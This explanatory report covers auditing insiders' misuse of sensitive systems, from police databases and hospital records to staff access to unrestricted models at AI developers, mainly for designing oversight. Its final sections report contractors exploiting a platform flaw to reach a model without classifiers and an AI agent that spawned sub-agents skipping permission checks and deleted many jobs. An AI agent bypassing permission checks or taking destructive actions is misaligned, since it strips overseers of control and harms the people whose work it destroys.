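The inspector general concluded that an audit of Hanssen's searches would have identified him as someone worth investigating. A commission led by former FBI director William Webster also thought the searches could have alerted an auditor, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002).

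However, an audit would have come too late to prevent the worst damage. The FBI introduced the case system in 1995. A decade earlier, Hanssen was carrying documents out of the building and had betrayed sources whom the Soviets later executed. At best, a reviewer who noticed him searching the system for references to himself in the late 1990s could have prevented his last two years of spying.

Hanssen told his debriefers that he would never have spied "if I had thought that the risk of detection was very great". His account is only modest support for log audits, because he had reasons to blame the FBI's security, the inspector general doubted some of his other explanations, and he said that detailed financial disclosure would have deterred him most.

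The inspector general recommended real-time alerts and a program to detect staff who were checking whether they were under investigation. The second takes little effort, since a computer can compare each search term with the user's own name, address and telephone number. More than two years after the arrest, the FBI replied that changing the old system "would not be a smart business decision" because a replacement was coming. GCN (2007) reported that a follow-up by the inspector general that year found security had improved but was still incomplete in places.

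### The chance of catching someone

Suppose an auditor reviews a random share s of all uses, and recognises misuse with probability r when looking at it. A single improper use leads to discovery only if the auditor picks it and also recognises it, which has probability s × r. The insider gets away with that use with probability 1 − sr. If the insider does it k times, and each time is independent of the others, the chance of getting away with all of them is (1 − sr)ᵏ. The chance that the auditor catches at least one is therefore

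1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ.

If the auditor reviews one use in 200 and always recognises misuse, an insider who misuses the system ten times has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of being caught. The table gives other cases, also assuming that the auditor always recognises misuse.

| Share reviewed | 1 misuse | 10 misuses | 100 misuses | 1,000 misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
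| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 4 | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Auditing a small sample of accesses catches habitual misusers but misses most others. The Queensland prison administrator who opened her son's records 62 times would have had a 27 per cent chance of being caught if auditors had checked one in every 200 accesses.

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching someone who misuses the system ten times, the auditor needs (1 − sr)¹⁰ = 0.05, where s is the share of uses reviewed and r is the share of misuse the reviewer recognises. This gives sr ≈ 0.26, so a perfect reviewer would have to read about a quarter of all uses. A reviewer who recognises half the misuse would have to read just over half of all uses, and one who recognises only a fifth would not reach 95 per cent even by reading everything.

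The formula is too optimistic about careful insiders because it treats each review as an independent chance to detect misuse. If r is one half, reviewing all ten improper uses would catch the insider 99.9 per cent of the time. But suppose half of insiders have a cover story that satisfies every reviewer, and the other half have none. Reviewing every use would then catch only half of the insiders, however often they misuse the system. To catch those with cover stories, the auditor needs better evidence, such as the case file behind the stated reason.

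The chance of catching misuse also depends on whether the auditor samples single questions or whole sessions. Suppose someone who wanted a biological weapon asked an unrestricted model 50 questions in one session. An auditor who sampled one question in 200 would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them, but might see nothing wrong with a single question about a virus. Reading the whole session would tell the auditor much more, but sampling one session in 200 would give only a 0.5 per cent chance of picking it. For a capability this dangerous, it makes sense to keep the number of users small enough that someone can review every session.

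### Every thousandth search

The main systems of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) pick one search in a thousand at random and cover the result with a lock screen until the user types a reason. The agency's data protection officer and their team then check whether the reason is plausible. If the user cancels the search or lets the screen time out, the data protection officer asks why they ran the search and why they abandoned it.

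The agency's management believes that the screen is a clear deterrent because staff encounter it in their daily work. This is plausible, since someone who makes 50 searches a day would see it about once a month. But an officer who makes ten improper searches has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and anyone who does see it needs to invent only one good reason.

The BKA found no misuse in 2018, two cases in 2019 and none in the first half of 2020. The government said the two cases proved that its controls work, but it did not say that the random checks had found them. One case involved the residents' register of another state, and the government had not listed that register among the systems sampled.

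Germany's Federal Police, a larger and separate force, had no random checks in its case and search systems but recorded 17 cases in 2018 alone. The customs service, which read its logs only on suspicion, confirmed two cases in three and a half years. These totals are weak evidence of which staff were more honest, because the agencies looked for cases in different ways.

Berlin's police officers must give a reason for every search in their main system by choosing one from a menu and adding details in free text. The force has made random checks since 2004. In 2020 it was planning to require a case number wherever possible and otherwise to have the computer check that the letters and digits entered looked plausible, presumably because some officers had been typing meaningless text. In the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *POLIKS II* (2024), the city's government rated compliance with data protection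 in the system as high.

Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, adjusted its own automated checks after the threatening letters, but its government did not say how many searches they cover. The government was also asked in the Hessischer Landtag whether the random prompt applied only to one police database, when most of the personal details in the letters could have come from the residents' register. If so, raising the sampling rate would have achieved little, since an officer could get an address from the register without being prompted.

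### What a clean sample proves

When an audit finds no misuse, managers may conclude that there isn't any. The result supports a weaker conclusion. If a share p of all uses is improper and the reviewer always recognises misuse, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

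(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is an upper 95 per cent bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would occur less than one time in twenty.

An organisation with 100,000 uses a year that checks one in 200 makes 500 checks. If all are clean, the upper bound on the rate of improper use is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, which is 600 uses a year. The true number may well be zero, but the audit has not ruled out several hundred. To rule out more than 20, the organisation would need about 15,000 clean checks.

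The result is weaker still if the reviewer misses some misuse. If the reviewer recognises only half of it, the bound doubles to 1,200 uses. Clean checks, however many there are, provide no evidence about insiders whose cover story would satisfy every reviewer.

Organisations can estimate r, the probability that a reviewer notices an improper search, by planting test cases. A security team could make 50 improper searches under ordinary staff accounts, with believable reasons, and give them to reviewers who don't know about the test. If the reviewers notice 20, r is roughly 0.4 for misuse of that kind. Without such a test, a clean audit could mean that the staff are honest or that the reviewers are not paying attention.

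### Random checks and targeted ones

Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare misuse. If 20 of those 100,000 uses are improper, an audit of 500 random entries has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Auditors therefore also check the entries that look most suspicious, such as searches for relatives, colleagues or celebrities.

Fabbri and LeFevre wrote that hospitals commonly checked their logs only after a complaint, or watched the records of well-known patients. Such checks find more misuse per hour of work, but only the kinds the auditor has thought of. Minnesota's review of its heaviest users, for example, missed John Hunt for years.

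Random checks can measure how common misuse is, unlike targeted checks, which select unrepresentative entries by design. Users also can't avoid random checks by behaving in a particular way. An auditor with time for 500 checks might reasonably use 400 on suspicious entries and 100 on random ones. If the random checks uncover misuse that the targeted ones should have caught, the targeting needs work.

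### False alarms

Software can screen every log entry, which removes the need to choose a sample. But it also raises false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real cases when misuse is rare.

Take the same 100,000 uses with 20 improper ones. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of improper uses and only 1 per cent of proper ones:

| | Uses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Improper | 20 | 18 |
| Proper | 99,980 | About 1,000 |
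| Total | 100,000 | About 1,018 |

Only 18 of the 1,018 alerts, or about one in 57, flag improper use. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take around 170 hours. Still, 500 checks drawn from the alerts would find about nine improper uses, compared with 0.1 from random sampling. But with dozens of false alerts for every real one, the reviewer might stop reading carefully, as with hospital overrides.

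Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 20 improper uses would give the auditor only two more real alerts, out of 1,020 in total. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal, but half of the alerts would be real only if the software flagged no more than about one in 5,500 proper uses.

A second, independent test can get close to that. If the auditor reads only the entries that both tests flag, about 16 improper uses and 10 proper ones remain, so most of the alerts are real. But independent tests are hard to find. For example, "searched at night" and "searched while off duty" would raise false alarms about many of the same people.

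### Explaining accesses from other records

Fabbri and LeFevre instead tried to set aside the accesses that had an obvious explanation. Hospital staff normally have a reason for opening a patient's record, and the hospital's database often contains that reason elsewhere. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. He doesn't have to type a reason, and he would need to create a false appointment to deceive the auditor.

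Their software looks for a chain of entries that links the patient to the member of staff. The shortest chain is an appointment that names both. A longer one might run from the patient to an appointment with Dr Mike, then to his department, and then to Dr Dave. General patterns of this kind, which they called explanation templates, can each explain many thousands of accesses. An administrator can write the templates or approve common ones that the software finds.

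They tested the method on one week of the Michigan hospitals' log, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. They reported that the method could explain over 94 per cent of accesses.

That figure needs care, because the software accepted an earlier access by the same person as an explanation for the next one. Repeat accesses made up most of the log. A nurse who snooped on a neighbour on Monday would have an explanation for doing it again on Tuesday. The harder test is the first time someone opens a particular record:

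| Explanations used | Share of first accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document naming the same doctor | About 11% |
| Short chains, with data on tests and medicines added | About 34% |
| Longer chains that combine two kinds of record | About 51% |
| Chains that also use groups of colleagues | About 73% |

The first figure is low mainly because hospitals book appointments under the doctor's name, but nurses and technicians also open the patient's record. The database did not record who worked with whom, so the researchers inferred it from the log by grouping staff who opened the same patients' records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students training there that week, who would have been listed under a different department.

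Each extension explained more accesses but made it easier for an improper one to slip through. To measure this, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses to the real log, pairing staff and patients at random. With broad groups of colleagues, more than 90 per cent of the accesses the software explained were real. But snoops look up relatives, former partners and colleagues rather than random patients, and some of those people will be on the snoop's own ward. The software would explain such an access as it would a proper one, so the test probably overstates how well the method would detect actual misuse.

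Volume is also a problem. Even if the software explained 94 per cent of 4.5 million weekly accesses, some 270,000 would remain unexplained. Many would be by staff who work all over the hospital, such as anaesthetists and the nurses who help with drips. An auditor could use the method to shorten the list but would still need another way to choose which of the remaining accesses to review.

Later researchers tried other signals. Menon and colleagues (2014), for example, compared the patients whose records each employee opened with those opened by similar employees. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reviews this early work and finds three weaknesses: logs with little context, a focus on single providers, such as one hospital, and no validated measures of success. The third is the most serious, because without confirmed cases of misuse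 to test against, nobody can tell what share of misuse a method catches.

At an AI developer, an evaluator's test plan could explain access in the way the appointment does, since it records who is testing which model for what. Most access for open-ended research would remain unexplained.

### Auditing someone who adapts

All the calculations so far assume that insiders don't react to the audit. In practice they may learn what the auditor checks and do something else. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the auditor moves first and the employee responds. The auditor chooses how likely each kind of access is to be checked and how severe the punishment will be. The employee learns both and then picks the violation that benefits them most.

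In a simplified version, an improper access is worth g points to the employee if nobody checks it and nothing if somebody does. With a probability p of a check and a penalty of x, the employee can expect

(1 − p) × g − p × x.

Suppose a hospital employee would gain 8 points from reading a celebrity's record and 4 from reading a neighbour's. The penalty is 4 points, and the auditor has time to check only one of the two records.

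| How the auditor divides the checks | Celebrity's record | Neighbour's record | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the celebrity's | −4 | 4 | Reads the neighbour's |
| Half and half | 2 | 0 | Reads the celebrity's |
| 60% celebrity's, 40% neighbour's | 0.8 | 0.8 | Gains little from either |

The 60–40 split leaves the employee the least to gain because it makes both records equally unattractive. If the auditor always checked the celebrity's record, the employee would turn to the neighbour's, and checking both equally often would leave the more tempting record underprotected. The split works even if the employee knows about it, as long as nobody can predict which record the auditor will check on a given day. Blocki and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

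The auditor doesn't need to check everything. Under the 60–40 split, a third record worth half a point to the employee needs no checks, because 0.8 points are available elsewhere. Blocki and colleagues proved more generally that, outside a few special cases, the auditor's best plan is either to leave a target unchecked or to check it just enough to lower its value to that of the employee's best option.

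A harsher penalty lets the auditor deter more violations in the same amount of time. To deter a violation, the auditor must check the access with a probability of at least g/(g + x). With a penalty of 4, the three records need probabilities of 67, 50 and 11 per cent, which add up to more than one auditor can do. With a penalty of 7, they need 53, 36 and 7 per cent, and one auditor can deter all three violations. The model also includes a loss to the hospital from harsher penalties, because they can make the whole workplace fearful and less productive even if the hospital never catches anyone.

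Choosing the penalty and the checks together is computationally hard. The quality of the plan can rise and fall several times as the penalty increases, so a simple search may settle on the wrong penalty. Blocki and colleagues found an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best plan in a reasonable time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some kinds of violation, as when one reviewer understands medical records and another understands billing.

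The model's weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. A hospital would have to know how much each violation is worth to an employee who may be acting out of jealousy, and employees differ. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having one auditor commit to a plan against many different people at once. The general problem is much harder, since finding the best plan can be computationally difficult with as few as two different opponents. An auditor who can't estimate the inputs can still use the main result by checking tempting targets more often and never letting staff learn that a valuable target goes unchecked.

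## What happens after misuse is found

Audits deter misuse only if people who are caught face consequences. An organisation can warn the person, take away their access, dismiss them, sue them or hand the case to prosecutors. These measures work best on people who have something to lose and would otherwise repeat the misuse.

### When a penalty deters

Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which treats an offence as a choice between likely gains and likely losses. In its simplest form, a penalty deters misuse when

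p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the organisation catches the person, F is what the penalty would cost them, and G is what they expect to gain.

Suppose someone offers a police officer $5,000 for one database search. If he has a 1 in 200 chance of getting caught, the penalty has to cost him more than $1 million to deter him. If the chance is 1 in 4, a penalty over $20,000 is enough, and losing his job would probably cost him more than that.

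In the formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. But real offenders respond much more to the chance of detection, which the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they have little chance of being caught.

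The social psychologist Tyler (2024) writes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. Careful audits that staff never notice will therefore deter few of them. Tyler also reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to get minor gains in compliance, and that other approaches work at least as well at lower cost. Much of this research is about ordinary crime, so it is only a rough guide to how insiders behave.

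### People the formula doesn't fit

A bored clerk who opens a neighbour's record probably hasn't estimated the chance of being caught or the size of the penalty. The clerk satisfies their curiosity at once, while the penalty may come years later or never. A heavier penalty is unlikely to deter the clerk, but an on-screen reminder might.

Spies often do weigh p and F, but they can also lower them. Hanssen lowered p by searching the FBI's system for signs that the bureau suspected him. A spy can lower F by leaving the country, as Snowden did before the first stories appeared. Someone who spies for a cause they believe in may think the result is worth any penalty an employer or a court could impose.

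The formula can fail completely for a person planning mass harm, who may expect to die or may not care what happens to them afterwards. Penalties also have a ceiling. US law already allows life imprisonment for developing a biological weapon, so an AI developer's threat of dismissal adds almost no deterrence.

### A warning the same night

A hospital trial gives the clearest evidence of what a mild response can do. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre. Monitoring software had flagged each of them between January and July 2018 for opening the record of a patient they weren't treating.

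The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access. It told them it had identified them opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. To keep the comparison fair, the hospital waited until the trial was over before disciplining everyone in both groups.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
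| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

At the unwarned group's rate, about 88 of the warned staff would have committed another violation. The speed of the email probably mattered too, since 27 per cent of the repeat violations in the unwarned group came within ten days of the first. A monthly review of the log would have been too late to prevent many of those.

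The warned staff received no penalty during the trial, though they may well have expected one. They had learned that somebody was watching, which fits the research on detection.

It isn't clear how the hospital chose whom to warn. Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" in the title but write that staff were "randomly selected", and the registry entry, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also describes it as randomised. If managers picked the people to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start, although it is hard to see how selection alone could produce 2 per cent against 40. The methods section also mentions an unrelated comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, so the paper probably wasn't proofread closely. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, the trial's lead sponsor, which sells software for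 detecting this kind of access.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, so the trial mostly shows that a warning stops people from going back to a particular record. It can't show whether warned employees asked a colleague to look instead, because the software would not have detected that. The trial also covered only one hospital and fairly mild misconduct, and 60 per cent of the unwarned staff stopped anyway. A spy who received the same warning email would learn which searches the software detects.

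### The sergeant and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded him and complained to the local sheriff's office, and the FBI arranged a sting. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate that supposedly belonged to a woman Albo had met at a strip club, saying he wanted to be sure she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his valid login, although he knew from his training that the department prohibited personal use of the database.

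A jury convicted Nathan Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

The CFAA punishes people who use a computer without authorisation and people who "exceed" their authorised access by using it to get information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". Much of the case was about the word "so", which the government thought covered the circumstances of the search. Under that reading, an employee who was allowed to open a file for a meeting would commit a crime by opening the same file to help with a job application.

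Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that "so" referred only to the method the definition had just mentioned, which was using a computer the person is allowed to use. A court should therefore ask whether the gates are "up or down", meaning whether the person can get into that file or database at all. Van Buren could, so his motive was irrelevant. Bell and LaPadula's reading rule doesn't depend on purpose either.

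Barrett had other reasons. The original 1984 law expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorised purposes, and Congress removed the word "purposes" in 1986. The losses that victims can sue for under the CFAA are mainly technical ones, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search hadn't damaged anything. The government's reading would also make criminals of millions of employees who send a personal email or read the news on a work computer. And guilt could depend on whether an employer had worded its rule as a ban on "accessing" the data or on "using" it.

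Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but can't take it for a joyride. He argued that permission to use someone else's property normally depends on the circumstances, and that a police officer with access to the department's bank account still commits embezzlement if he spends the money on himself. Thomas thought Congress had broadened the law by removing the word "purposes". He compared this to a park changing its sign from "no unleashed dogs" to "no dogs", which still bans unleashed dogs. He was less worried about personal emails, because the CFAA requires intent and might not cover behaviour that is "common and tolerated" at work.

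One of Thomas's examples is close to the problem of dangerous AI capabilities. Another part of the CFAA covers people who exceed their access to obtain restricted data about atomic weapons. He wrote that, on the majority's reading, a scientist who may open the blueprints for any legitimate reason would be immune under that provision if he took them to help an unfriendly nation build a bomb. Other laws would still cover the scientist, but Barrett's opinion doesn't directly answer the example.

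### Closing the gate

The Supreme Court left open whether an employer can block access with a written policy or has to use a technical barrier. In October 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose area includes Pennsylvania, ruled on a case brought by NRA Group, a debt collection firm. The firm's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) reprints the opinion.

Nicole Durenleau, a manager at the firm, was at home with COVID when she needed a password to renew a state licence due that day. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who signed in as her and found the password. The next day Badaczewski signed in again and emailed her a spreadsheet of passwords. Both women broke company policy. The judges held that current employees don't violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer rules unless there is "code-based hacking". The Supreme Court declined to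 review the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

That refusal doesn't make the ruling binding elsewhere. NRA Group pointed to remarks by two other appeals courts that an employee who uses a colleague's login obtains information in an unauthorised way. Those remarks would matter in a case like Snowden's.

For employers, the practical lesson of both cases is that if a system closes access when a task ends, the CFAA probably applies to an insider who breaks in afterwards. If access stays open and only a policy forbids private use, it probably doesn't. Even temporary access leaves a gap, because an evaluator who asks a private question during an approved session is using access that is still open.

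### Other ways to punish a forbidden purpose

| Law or agreement | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | Any use the employer has clearly forbidden | An employee can lose a job but can't pay for a disaster |
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Obtaining US driver records for a use the law doesn't permit | Covers only those records |
| Trade secret law | Taking information that is valuable because it is secret | May not cover a model's answer to a question about a virus |
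| Laws on bribery, stalking and espionage | The wrong behind the search | Prosecutors have to prove more than an improper search |
| Laws on biological weapons | Developing or acquiring an agent for use as a weapon | Evidence may come too late |

The driver records law shows that Congress can make purpose part of an offence. Other legal routes are less certain. The jury had also convicted Van Buren of a form of fraud that covers bribery, but an appeals court threw out that conviction too.

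The Third Circuit directed employers towards claims for breach of contract, fraud and negligence. IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025), a commentary on an earlier version of the opinion, recommends well-drafted non-disclosure agreements. But a promise not to disclose information doesn't forbid using it privately, so an AI developer would also need staff to agree in writing to use a model only for approved tasks. A stated purpose for each session would then help prove a breach.

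The judges also decided that the passwords weren't trade secrets, because they had no economic value apart from what they protected. Model weights would very likely pass that test, since a competitor would pay a great deal for them.

### Uneven discipline and silent colleagues

Thomas's remark about tolerated behaviour points to a problem for employers that enforce their rules only occasionally. An employee who has watched everyone else break a rule can argue that it wasn't really in force.

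In its written policy, NRA Group threatened to immediately dismiss employees who used its systems for anything except collecting debts. Yet on the day the licence was due, its chief executive told Durenleau by email, "How you do it, is your problem." The firm later gave Durenleau only a final warning for moving 146 accounts into a group that counted towards her bonuses, which she apparently believed she was allowed to do. It then dismissed Badaczewski the day after it found out that she had used Durenleau's login.

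Both women had also complained of sexual harassment, and the firm sued Durenleau within weeks of Badaczewski's dismissal. The judges wrote that the timing made the suit look "preemptive—or even retaliatory". The firm denies this, and the harassment claims had not gone to trial. Employees who see a case like this may decide that managers use security rules against staff, and keep quiet about breaches they notice.

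Harsh penalties can silence colleagues too. Some members of Teixeira's unit held back partly because they feared security officials would overreact. Half of the NSA's known cases came to light because somebody spoke up, so silence can substantially lower the chance of detection. Suppose an insider has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and faces a penalty of 10 points, making the expected penalty 2 points. If the employer doubles the penalty and colleagues become so reluctant to report that the chance falls to 8 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 1.6 points.

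A published scale of penalties, like the escalating penalties the FBI introduced for repeated negligence, might avoid this. People can report a small breach more easily if they know it won't end a colleague's career. The evidence is thin because it comes from individual cases, without measurements of how reporting changes with the penalty.

### When the first act is the last

If an employee would have snooped five times, a warning that stops them after the first prevents four-fifths of the harm. But when an insider needs only one session with an unrestricted model to get what they want, even a warning the same night prevents nothing unless someone can still stop them from using what they got.

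Deterrence has the same limit. A penalty that deters nine in ten potential snoopers is a great success for a hospital. But the tenth person, who is probably the one who cared least about the penalty, could still kill thousands of people with a biological weapon.

AI developers can still use sanctions against staff who share logins, enter meaningless reasons or use an unrestricted model because it is more convenient than the normal one. These people will probably stop if they are warned promptly, and auditors will then have fewer innocent breaches to sort through when they look for a dangerous one.

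## Staff access to unrestricted models at AI developers

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report set out its rules for exempting people from the usual safeguards on its models. Its August 2026 report disclosed several failures, including a fault that had left about 50,000 contractors without biological classifiers for eleven months. The fault was still present when the February report came out.

### Who gets an exemption

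Anthropic exempts some customers from its blocking classifiers if they have a legitimate business need, and it vets them by hand. Until November 2025, an exemption for a large organisation covered everyone who worked there. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company has still reviewed the organisation's security as a whole but has limited exempt access to employees who can show that they need it. In November 2025, Anthropic also began asking whether a customer's activities or plans for the model could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

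For US government users, Anthropic relies on the government's own vetting. Its service without classifiers runs only on isolated secret and top-secret networks, where the company will serve as many cleared users as it has capacity for. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold such clearances. Agencies may add their own limits, but Jack Teixeira needed only a clearance and an account to read intelligence unrelated to his job. Anthropic also trained the government model to refuse less for classified work, and found in tests that the model sometimes cooperated with kinds of misuse the company had not meant to allow.

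Anthropic trains a helpful-only variant of each production model as part of testing, and it describes the limits on using these variants by task. Staff use them to measure dangerous abilities, to produce training data for classifiers, and to play users with dangerous expertise in automated tests of other models. They generally don't use them for coding or ordinary advice. An auditor could check staff use against this list, because using a helpful-only model for everyday coding would clearly fall outside it.

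A separate program or a person has to enforce limits on what staff can use an unrestricted model for, because the model itself is unlikely to follow them. Anthropic found that its helpful-only model seldom refused a request, even when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) included a rule to refuse. If a developer writes "answer only questions about virology" in the system prompt, a user who asks about something else will probably still get an answer.

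Outsiders who test Anthropic's classifiers work under a much narrower rule. They may use the model only to try to get answers to eight harmful questions about biology. It is much easier to check a prompt against eight questions than against a purpose like "safety research". Anthropic pays these hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, and on average more than 100 of them are active each month. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and reach the model by a separate route that Anthropic can monitor.

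Anthropic also limits where staff may first use a new model. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company began with restricted use of Model 2, which it had no plans to release, in parts of the company that had better controls.

An unrestricted model can have the same weights as a restricted one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with broader classifiers, and Mythos 5 by invitation only. In such cases, a setting determines which version a user gets, and a wrong setting can give thousands of people access to the unrestricted one at once.

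### The setting that turned off the record

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgments in training. Anthropic gets many of its contractors through outside vendors. It deployed its first models with biological classifiers in May 2025, but The Next Web reported that the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and made around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most could ask whatever they liked, instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

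The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so no reviewer received an alert.

Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors. It later wrote that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable type of attacker it worries about, a person or small group with limited resources seeking a known type of weapon. The flag gave these contractors freedom similar to that of an exemption, though nobody had decided they should have it. There were about five times as many of them as people who could hold exemptions outside the government service.

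Anthropic regularly sent identical sets of prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. The same test on the contractors' platforms would probably have shown almost immediately that nothing was blocking harmful requests. But the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk when it wrote the February report.

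The missing control was a log that keeps running when blocking is off. Developers often have good reason to switch off blocking, since evaluators and red-teamers need the answers, but they rarely have reason to stop logging too, because auditors most need records of the traffic that is exempt from blocking. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for software engineers, recommends separate switches for the two. It also suggests regularly testing the system with input it should catch, so that engineers can tell whether a lack of alerts means there was nothing to catch or the system is broken.

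An expiry date on the flag would also have helped. If the flag had lapsed after a month, someone would have had to renew it for a named group of users and would probably have noticed that the group included tens of thousands of contractors.

### What the later review could find

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It could do this only because the platforms had kept the raw conversations. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

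| Where the transcript came from | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary contractors did not openly ask for help with biological weapons. Sonnet 5 read every message, so it would have missed a blunt request only by failing to recognise it. Anthropic could estimate how often that happens by checking what share of the requests Sonnet 5 flagged in the red-teaming exercises, where people deliberately asked for harmful content.

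The review is much weaker evidence about the red-teamers. Thirty transcripts showed no misuse, but as many as one in ten of the 378 could still involve it. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Because red-teamers were employed to ask for dangerous information, such a person's requests would not have looked suspicious.

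The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are the most relevant to insider access. The great majority were presumably evaluations or other safety work. To confirm that, a reviewer would have to compare each transcript with the work the person was assigned at the time.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and it expects an attacker to need sustained help. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average 2,660 per person. Someone could have spread dozens of questions over many short conversations, so everything a person asked over the whole period is more informative than the length of each conversation. The review also covered only biology, so it wouldn't have detected a contractor who used the models to attack computer systems.

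A review can also miss incidents because its search leaves out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had left out. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

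Because of the contractor gap, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that it now thought similar problems more likely. This caution seems right, because the review could reduce worries only about this gap, and the gap showed that a safeguard could be off for most of a year without anyone knowing.

### A key that reached too far

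In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a long password that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models unrelated to their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview running without its biological classifiers.

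Anthropic responded only after an outsider spoke up. It cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks.

The platform's key was not restricted to the contractors' assigned task. If it had reached only the models they were there to label, stealing it would have gained them very little. Anthropic had limited the purposes for which partner organisations could use Mythos Preview, but the contractors had never agreed to that limit. A key tied to one project, a short list of models and an end date would have enforced the limit whether or not its holder had agreed to it.

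Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of weapons work low. thezvi agreed, but was much more concerned about distillation, training another model on a stronger model's answers. A reviewer looking for dangerous biology could easily miss distillation, because someone trying to copy a model's programming skill would ask it ordinary programming questions. It is better to check whether the contractor's work called for that model at all.

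These contractors also differ from Nathan Van Buren, who searched a police database he could already open with his login. The contractors had to get around a barrier, so US hacking law would more plausibly apply to them.

### Agents outside the log

In the third failure, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that works by itself and can run commands, an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's systems did not log the employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents because of the deletion, as ai.rud.is pointed out.

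These agents were unrestricted in that they could act without permission checks. This differs from a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An insider could do more damage with a helpful-only model that also ran without permission checks, because it would comply with a harmful request and no check would block its actions.

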